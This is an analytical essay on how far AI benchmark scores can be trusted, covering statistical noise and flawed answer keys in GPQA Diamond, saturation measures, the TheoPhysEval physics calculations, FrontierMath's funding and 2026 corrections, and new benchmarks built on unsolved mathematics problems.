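Test settings can affect a model's score far more than who runs the test. *The Metanym Game* (2026) limited the length of replies, which left Gemini 3.1 Pro with only 95 readable answers to the 198 questions. It got 82 right, which would have given it a score of 41%. After the researchers raised the limit and asked the unanswered questions again, the score was 80.8%, still well below the 95.5% that Vals AI measured.

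### Why the leaders can't be ranked

At a score of 95% on 198 questions, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) = 0.015

or about 1.5 points, so the true value could lie anywhere from roughly 92% to 98%. The lead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview over GPT-5.6 Sol is a quarter of a point. That is half a question, which is possible because Vals AI asks each question with two different prompts. If the two scores are treated as independent, none of the models in the first 24 places differs from the leader by more than chance could explain. Comparing models question by question would separate some of them, but not the top three, which are less than two questions apart.

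The two leaderboards also differ by more than the leaders do. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% at Vals AI and 95.3% at Artificial Analysis.

### Flawed questions and the ceiling

Some Diamond questions contain mistakes, as the NYU post acknowledges. If the official answer is wrong, a model that works out the right one loses the mark, so flawed questions limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. For the complete set, the post puts this ceiling at 74%, the rate at which experts supported the official answers. Diamond's ceiling must be higher because it required experts to agree with the official answer, but they could have agreed for the wrong reasons. The post therefore gives a range of 74% to 100% for Diamond. Its author suspects that such false agreement was rare but has not measured it.

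A rough calculation supports that suspicion. If 26% of the submitted questions were flawed, and experts matched the official answers to those only by luck, a quarter of the time, they must have answered 79% of the sound questions correctly to reach 65% overall. Both experts would agree with the official answer on 62% of the sound questions and 6% of the flawed ones. Flawed questions would then make up about 3% of those that passed, or seven out of 198, and the ceiling would be near 97%. Shared misconceptions among experts would lower it. If the estimate is about right, the best models have already reached the ceiling.

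A statistical check gives a similar number. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions on which weak models answer almost at random while strong models settle on an option other than the official answer. It flags 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions (3.6%). The paper treats GPQA's answers as correct and suggests that the wrong options were tempting, as their writers intended. But a wrong official answer would produce the same pattern, and only a specialist could tell which explanation applies.

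*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an audit by a single independent researcher who relied heavily on language models, gives a much higher estimate: 26% or more of Diamond questions are defective. This is hard to reconcile with scores above 95%, unless the models memorised the official answers or most of the defects leave the intended answer recognisable. The audit counts missing parameters and copying errors as defects, and these may well leave the answer recognisable. The NYU post describes a physics question with faulty wording and an error in a formula, where a physicist could still tell which option the writer meant.

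A model can score above the ceiling only by predicting the mistakes that question writers make, or by having seen the answers.

### How common saturation is

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated and treats it as typical of tests made of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours.

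Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, GPQA among them, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divided it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, they defined

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

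That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14. Calculated this way from the top five scores on Vals AI's leaderboard, GPQA Diamond's index is 0.97. With the full number of questions it is 0.64, which they would class as moderate. When they used the full number on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a loose estimate, and the comparisons between types of benchmark are more dependable.

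In one of those comparisons, the 8 benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as the 52 public ones. With only 8 private benchmarks, a moderate benefit from secrecy could easily go unnoticed. More importantly, hiding questions is meant to prevent recall and can't stop models from getting better at the task, so a private test can work as intended and still saturate because models have learned the skill.

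Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the simple trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller for longer tests. Multiple-choice tests did not saturate noticeably faster than tests with open answers.

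### Unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids two weaknesses of GPQA, which has published questions and multiple-choice options. Specialists in theoretical physics contributed 50 research calculations whose answers were not publicly available. Most of the answers are numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

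Five AI agents, each a model with software for writing and running programs, tried every problem once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about $2.30 each. In a single run of 50 problems, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. The gaps between strong and weak models are much larger than this range. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one point behind GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis, but solved 15 fewer of these problems. Models with similar scores on a saturated test can therefore differ considerably in ability.

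The answer key again contained errors. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. After consulting the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Checking only disagreements misses any mistake that the model and the specialist share, so the true score could be slightly lower. With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which required finding an equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and the intended solution involved some play on the terms in the question.

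These problems exclude recall of a published answer much better than GPQA does, but not completely, because some specialists had used AI tools while working out their solutions and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak. Many of the problems are also near copies of published calculations by design. The most common way to write a problem was to take a calculation from a recent paper and change it enough that the old answer was no help. One problem takes a black hole calculation from a paper set in five-dimensional spacetime and moves it to four dimensions. The solver has to adapt the equations, deal with points where they break down, and write a program to solve them numerically.

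That problem also shows the difference between repeating a method and adapting it. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra made the necessary changes to the formulas.

Many of the physics problems depend on formulas from particular papers, yet most agents did almost as well without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the research literature. The strongest models, then, recalled the published method and used it to carry out a new calculation.

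This is stronger evidence of reasoning than a high score on GPQA Diamond, where a model can recognise the right option or may have seen it before. It is still evidence about known techniques, as Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research. The collection contains no important open problems because they advised contributors to publish such results directly.

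## Unpublished mathematics problems with checkable answers (FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 4)

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, almost all of which Epoch AI keeps unpublished. Mathematicians write the problems, a program marks the answers, and the hardest problems amount to small research projects. As with the unpublished physics calculations in TheoPhysEval, models have no published answers to memorise. FrontierMath is older and larger than TheoPhysEval, with results going back to November 2024. Those results need careful reading because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of the solutions, and because Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in 2026.

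### How mathematicians write the problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires each problem to be new and unpublished. A program must be able to check the answer exactly, so it can be a whole number, a matrix or a formula, for example. The chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics must be less than 1%. Other mathematicians then check each problem for mistakes, ambiguities and shortcuts, and assess its difficulty rating. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first version.

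Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate or olympiad mathematics, Tier 2 to advanced graduate courses, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early PhD. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025. Its problem writers are mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a short project in their own field and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

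The first complete version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published twelve of these as samples, which left 290 and 48 for testing.

### A sample problem

One of the public samples asks for a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which *p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*) has at least three factors, not all of them linear, and then for the value of *p*(19). The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers of *x*, with a coefficient of 1 on *x*¹⁹ and −19 on *x*. For any polynomial, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*) is divisible by *x* − *y*, because it equals zero whenever *x* = *y*, but the other factor usually can't be broken down any further.

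The obvious candidate, *x*¹⁹, fails because all 19 of its factors are linear. What works is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, from a family that mathematics students often meet, defined by

*p*(*t* + 1/*t*) = *t*¹⁹ + 1/*t*¹⁹

Multiplying *t* by any complex number *s* with *s*¹⁹ = 1 leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so it gives a second number at which *p* has the same value. There are 19 such values of *s*. The value *s* = 1 produces the factor *x* − *y*, and the other 18 form nine pairs that each produce one quadratic factor, making ten factors in all.

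The calculation is then easy. The list starts with 2 and 19, and each later number is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that, which gives 359, then 6,802, then 128,879. If the initial 2 counts as number zero, the answer is number 19, which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody will guess a 25-digit number by luck. But the marking program checks only the number, and a full solution also needs a proof that no other polynomial meets the conditions. A model can skip that proof and still get full marks by guessing that the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 19 works.

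### What happens in a test run

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the instructions that every model receives. The model can think at length, write Python programs and run them for up to 30 seconds each. Nothing carries over from one program to the next. The standard harness has no web search.

The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes. If it reaches 660,000, its next message must be its answer. It submits that answer as a small Python function, which also has 30 seconds to run. For the polynomial problem, this would do:

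```
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for i in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19 * b - a
    return b
```

A model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. Its explanation does not affect the score.

The budget was a tenth of this until November 2025, when Epoch AI raised it because models were increasingly running out. The change probably had a modest effect on scores at first. GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% in a run with the larger budget, but it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so at least one point of the gain must have come from other problems.

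### From under 2% to 98%

Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models when the benchmark launched in November 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the harder problems and called them "extremely challenging". According to Sina, Tao thought the hardest might remain too difficult for models for several years.

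A month later OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for the gap: a better harness, more test-time compute, and a different set of problems (180 from an early version, compared with 290).

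The difference in problem sets is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A quarter of the 180 problems is 45. If the public o3 had solved the same 45, and all of them were still in the larger set, it would have scored about 15% even if it had failed every newer problem. OpenAI's figure therefore probably describes a stronger system than the one customers could use.

Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows. The first five rows come from Epoch AI's tests on the old problems, and the last two from the corrected version of June 2026.

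| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 10% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (Tiers 1 to 3), GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

Some early scores are slightly too low for technical reasons. Epoch AI marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong on 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems because the connection kept failing. Grok 4's score of 2% in July 2025 means one correct answer, and network errors affected eight of its attempts.

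The June scores for Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's standard harness, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the company's own figure for that model, 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems now used for testing, ahead of 87.8% for Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those 41 problems can no longer rank the leading models. Suppose GPT-6 Astra solved everything that Fable 5 did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four problems on which they differed would still favour the same model one time in eight by chance. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Fourteen months earlier, the best score had been about 5%, and Epoch AI had written on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved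 by AI for decades.

### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

When FrontierMath appeared, few people knew that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

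Under the contract, Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. OpenAI gave it shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about any of this, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them and promised to inform future contributors before they take part.

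The arrangement undermined the benchmark's main selling point, its secrecy, for the company whose result had attracted the most attention. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or tuned its models to them. The natural check is whether its models do worse on the problems the company has never seen, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that no such results seemed to be public.

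### Scores on the withheld problems

Tier 4 allowed a cleaner check because Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 test problems from OpenAI, including the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one in the standard harness. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. Five of the eight were among the 20 withheld problems, and three were among the 28 that OpenAI held.

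That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But there were only eight successes, and if they had been spread randomly across the 48 problems, five or more would have fallen in the withheld group 18% of the time. The 95% range for the difference runs very roughly from 37 points in favour of the withheld problems to 8 points in favour of those OpenAI held. This test therefore can't rule out an 8-point advantage on the problems OpenAI held, which would be large compared with the total score of 17%.

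The count was not final, because in January 2026 Epoch AI found that its marking program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro was among the models that had solved it.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* repeats the comparison with a stronger model. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it reports.

| Test | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch AI withheld them |
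|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

Neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences is statistically significant. Chance would produce a gap as unlikely as the one on Tier 4 about 7% of the time. The gap on Tiers 1 to 3 instead suggests an advantage from access, but chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. The Tiers 1 to 3 comparison is also a weaker check, because OpenAI had all 290 questions and lacked only some of the solutions.

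The two Tier 4 results come from the same 48 problems, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the 20 withheld problems are easier, every model will do better on them, which could hide a real advantage on the other 28. Errors could have the same effect, since up to 19 of the 48 problems had them and the flawed problems may not have been evenly split between the two groups.

Results from other companies are more informative because OpenAI's access is exclusive. Anthropic had neither the problems nor the solutions when Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, and its models had been given the questions only during testing. Privileged access may have helped OpenAI's models at some point, but models can reach scores at this level without it.

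### The errors that peer review missed

Epoch AI knew at launch that some problems would be wrong. A second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, but the true rate was several times higher.

According to Sina, OpenAI found more errors than expected in the benchmark while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June.

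| | Old version | Corrected | Removed | New version | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Peer review probably missed so many errors because the problems are hard, which is also what makes them useful. If a problem takes a specialist days to solve, a reviewer also needs days to be sure of the answer. A slip anywhere in a long calculation changes a 25-digit answer completely, while the argument still looks sound.

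GPT-5.5 was run on both versions of the test, so its results show how the errors affected scores. It scored 35% on the old Tier 4 (about 17 of 48 problems) and about 73% on the new one (30 of 41). The Decoder reports the new score as about 75%, a difference of one problem. The model, budget and instructions were the same both times, so none of the 38-point increase can come from an improvement in the model's ability.

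The counts show where they came from, assuming that its first 17 successes were all on problems that did not change.

| Step | Correct | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| Without the 7 removed problems | 17 | 41 | 41% |
| With all 12 corrected problems solved | 29 | 41 | 71% |
| Actual score on the new version | 30 | 41 | 73% |

The corrections can explain at most this much. It would be surprising if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems and still failed about 40% of the others. If it did equally well on both kinds, it solved 9 of the corrected problems and 21 of the 29 unchanged ones, four more than before. Those four could be due to differences between runs, since GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but not the same six. Under either assumption, errors in the answer key account for most of the apparent gap.

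GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, close to GPT-5.5's 35%, so it would probably have scored near 70% on the new one. Much of the jump from 38% to Fable 5's 88% therefore comes from repairs to the test.

The models still improved a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, according to The Decoder, or at most 4 correct answers out of 48. Even if it had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only 16 of 41, or 39%. At least half of the gap between it and Fable 5 must therefore be real progress, leaving aside chance variation in a single run.

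Models' scores on the new version may be slightly too high, because language models flagged the suspicious problems and, as with the physics answers, could have missed errors in the answer key that they also made.

### The estimate that less than 70% was within reach

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) tried to estimate how many problems existing models could solve with unlimited attempts. It appeared before anyone knew how many of the problems were flawed. Greg Burnham, who ran the study, gave GPT-5 the Tiers 1 to 3 problems 32 times and calculated pass@k.

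| Attempts | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the previous one, so the total seemed to be heading for a limit just under 50%. Burnham then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

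Including all of Epoch AI's other runs on file, from six groups of tests, brought the total solved to 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Burnham allowed 7 more percentage points for further attempts by GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the other models, for a limit of about 70%. He attributed up to 10 percentage points of the remaining 30% to errors in the problems, which left about 20% of the benchmark out of reach of the models available at the time.

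The audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. At most 10 of the flawed problems can be public samples, so between 162 and 172 of the 290 test problems were sound. Models had solved 165 of the 290 by October 2025, so they may have solved nearly every problem that could be solved as written.

The match is probably not that exact. An error in the wording can leave the intended answer recognisable, so some of the 165 solved problems may have been flawed, in which case some sound ones were still unsolved. But a wrong answer key produces the pattern that Burnham observed, because extra attempts never help when the program rejects the correct answer, though they do help with a problem that a model solves one time in twenty. The ten problems that remained unsolved after 100 more attempts may have been impossible to get right.

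Part of the limit was real. GPT-5 solved 134 problems in its 32 runs, and other models solved 31 that it never did. Burnham's estimate was also reasonable given the evidence available, which showed uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and it allowed for five times as many. It was probably correct about scores on the old test, but the interpretation that a fifth of the mathematics was beyond the models no longer holds.

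The same correction suggests that Tiers 1 to 3 were nearly saturated some time before anyone noticed. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version, or 145 problems. If none of those were flawed, it solved 84% to 90% of the sound problems. Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version a few months later.

### Answers found by a shortcut

As with the physics calculations, the steps of a solution may be in the literature even when the problem is not. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows this kind of search, and finding and applying obscure results is a large part of mathematicians' work, but the problem was less novel than its author believed.

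Access to the literature had already made a visible difference in the October 2025 study. ChatGPT Agent, the only system there with a web search tool according to Burnham, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. No other system had more than 7 such problems. Burnham explains that some problems require adapting little-known results, which search makes easier to find.

Models also reached answers by assuming something they had not proved, as in the polynomial example. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems across all runs, and Sina reports that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. A mathematician could not publish such an argument, although proofs often begin with a correct guess about which pattern holds.

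The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was hard to answer with this kind of shortcut. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that AI systems had previously tried numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. This is one mathematician's judgement of one solution, but it is more direct evidence about reasoning than the score is. The marking program would have given the same point for a correct answer that relied on a lucky assumption. This is one reason why *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer benchmark of open problems, accepts only complete proofs that a computer can check.

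## Mathematics problems with no published solution

An open problem in mathematics is one that nobody is known to have solved. A model that proves an open conjecture can't have copied the proof from its training data, unless specialists had overlooked an existing proof.

Problems thought to be open sometimes already have published solutions. In October 2025 some OpenAI researchers announced breakthroughs by GPT-5 on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found old papers that already solved them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash, and one executive deleted the post making the claim. Finding a lost paper is useful to mathematicians, but it shows an ability to search rather than to solve the problem.

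An open problem can also be close to published work. It may be solvable by slightly changing the proof of a similar theorem or by combining two published techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom, who created the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, therefore treat contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution from the literature. Further along the scale, it recombines known results, which can amount to real research. It is often hard to tell where a particular proof falls.

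### The solutions announced in 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep.

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture said that if a map moves the points of a space according to polynomial formulas and magnifies small volumes by the same factor everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also reverse it. Alpöge's example is a map of three-dimensional space that meets these conditions but that no polynomial formulas can reverse, and anyone can check it with ordinary algebra.

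The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was proved in stages. It concerns certain zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2. In September an unreleased version of Claude made a major improvement on decades-old work on the problem, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In October an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had never excluded a strip of any fixed width. AI then helped to prove the full hypothesis in November.

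*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October an OpenAI model also resolved Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem asks whether one algorithm can tell if any given equation, built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable kind of formula, and the model's proof avoids that step.

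These problems were famous, and specialists had worked on them for decades, so an overlooked solution is very unlikely. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the results known by July an existence proof, meaning they show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. An existence proof does not establish how often AI can do so.

### Why announcements give no success rate

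In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) lists four shortcomings of this kind of evidence. Companies announce successes but keep quiet about failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts or how much computing a result took. It is often unclear how much human mathematicians helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems.

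OpenAI's release of ten results in August shows why the number of failed attempts matters. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) presents them as a selection, and each resolves or substantially advances a long-standing problem. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 per problem but not how many problems it had tried without success. The announcement is therefore consistent with very different success rates. At $2,000 per problem, 20 attempts would mean a 50% success rate and a cost of $4,000 per solution, while 1,000 attempts would mean a 1% success rate and a cost of $200,000 per solution.

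On 6 October OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 papers on 372 problems, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). According to Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI therefore published results on about 9% of the problems attempted and full solutions to about 6%. The release includes complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, for 42% of the 372 problems, or about 4% of all those attempted. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

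This release also addresses some of Tao's other objections. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which leaves little room for human guidance. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and the one on the zeros of Riemann's function did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems, so the 6% depends on how hard they were.

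### Three ways to test models on unsolved problems

A benchmark can remove most of these uncertainties by fixing the problems, the budget and the software in advance and reporting every failure. But marking the answers is difficult because nobody has a solution to compare them with.

FrontierMath Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in early 2026, consists of problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids, far too many to search. For other problems, the model must write an algorithm, which the checking program runs on examples that mathematicians have never been able to solve.

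Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed problems to rate how significant a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough. The contributors also guessed how long the mathematician best placed to solve each problem would need for a 50% chance of success, with answers ranging from one week to ten years. Making these judgements in advance prevents people from deciding after a model succeeds that the problem was never important.

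The design excludes most of mathematics, though, because a typical open problem asks for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that can be checked. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems are unsolvable, for reasons such as the object not existing or being too large to check. HorizonMath, a similar benchmark with 101 problems, accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, but treats them as conjectures until somebody proves them.

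FrontierMath Erdős requires a Lean proof instead. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 still open in August 2026. He had previously criticised using the website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. For the new set, Bloom chose only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

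A model can answer each conjecture with a proof or a disproof, so a false conjecture is still a fair question. Software from the organisation that develops Lean checks that the submission proves exactly the intended statement and assumes nothing extra. The model has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

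Lean provides this certainty, but a model may find a correct argument and still fail to express it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the published disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The published disproof cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain, so the Lean version had to prove it from scratch.

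In First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, researchers contribute questions from their own work for which they have unpublished solutions. The organisers run each AI system themselves, with no human help, and expert referees grade the written proofs without knowing which system produced them.

| | FrontierMath Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 50 in July 2026, unsolved | 68, unsolved in August 2026 | 10 per batch, solved but unpublished |
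| What a model submits | An object or an algorithm | A proof or disproof in Lean | A written proof |
| Who or what checks it | A program written for each problem | Lean | Two or three referees |
| Does a solution exist? | Not always | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Main gap in coverage | General statements that need a proof | Mathematics that is hard to express in Lean | Problems beyond what the contributors could solve |

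The known solutions in First Proof are short, at most 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third, so the problems are probably easier than those Bloom chose, which many people had tried and failed to solve over decades. A failure on First Proof is more informative, though, because the problems are known to be solvable.

### Removed problems and changing rules for credit

FrontierMath Open Problems records which problems have been solved and by whom. It does not produce a score that can rank models, because later models can look up published solutions and Epoch AI removes solved problems from the benchmark.

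The benchmark began with 14 problems. At that time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers but showed little promise on the open versions. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it.

By August some of the problems had been solved, and Epoch AI had to decide whom to credit. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a rare kind of symmetry, described by the Mathieu group M₂₃. Its solvers had used AI, and one of them thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch AI credited humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people had found with Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and relabelled several. It now suggests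 counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. The relabelling alone could therefore have raised a count of AI's successes in September.

Epoch AI has also removed five problems for reasons other than a valid solution. It found that the checking programs for two of them could miss correct answers, lost confidence that a third had a counterexample small enough to check, and decided that the other two weren't significant enough. An AI system had already produced a solution to one of those two, so removing it lowers the count of AI successes. The decision may well be right, but the ratings were meant to settle this kind of judgement beforehand.

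### Two of 68 Erdős problems

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models when FrontierMath Erdős launched in September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models solved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

The gap between two solved problems and none could easily be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero about one time in eight. Repeated attempts give better evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each attempt cost less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed every time. Excluding the two original successes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight out of eight attempts and the other models in none out of eight, although the agent's settings varied in the extra attempts.

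The budget limit also affected the result. OpenAI hadn't yet announced GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices and let it spend over $500 on a problem. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this disproof because it cost $405.

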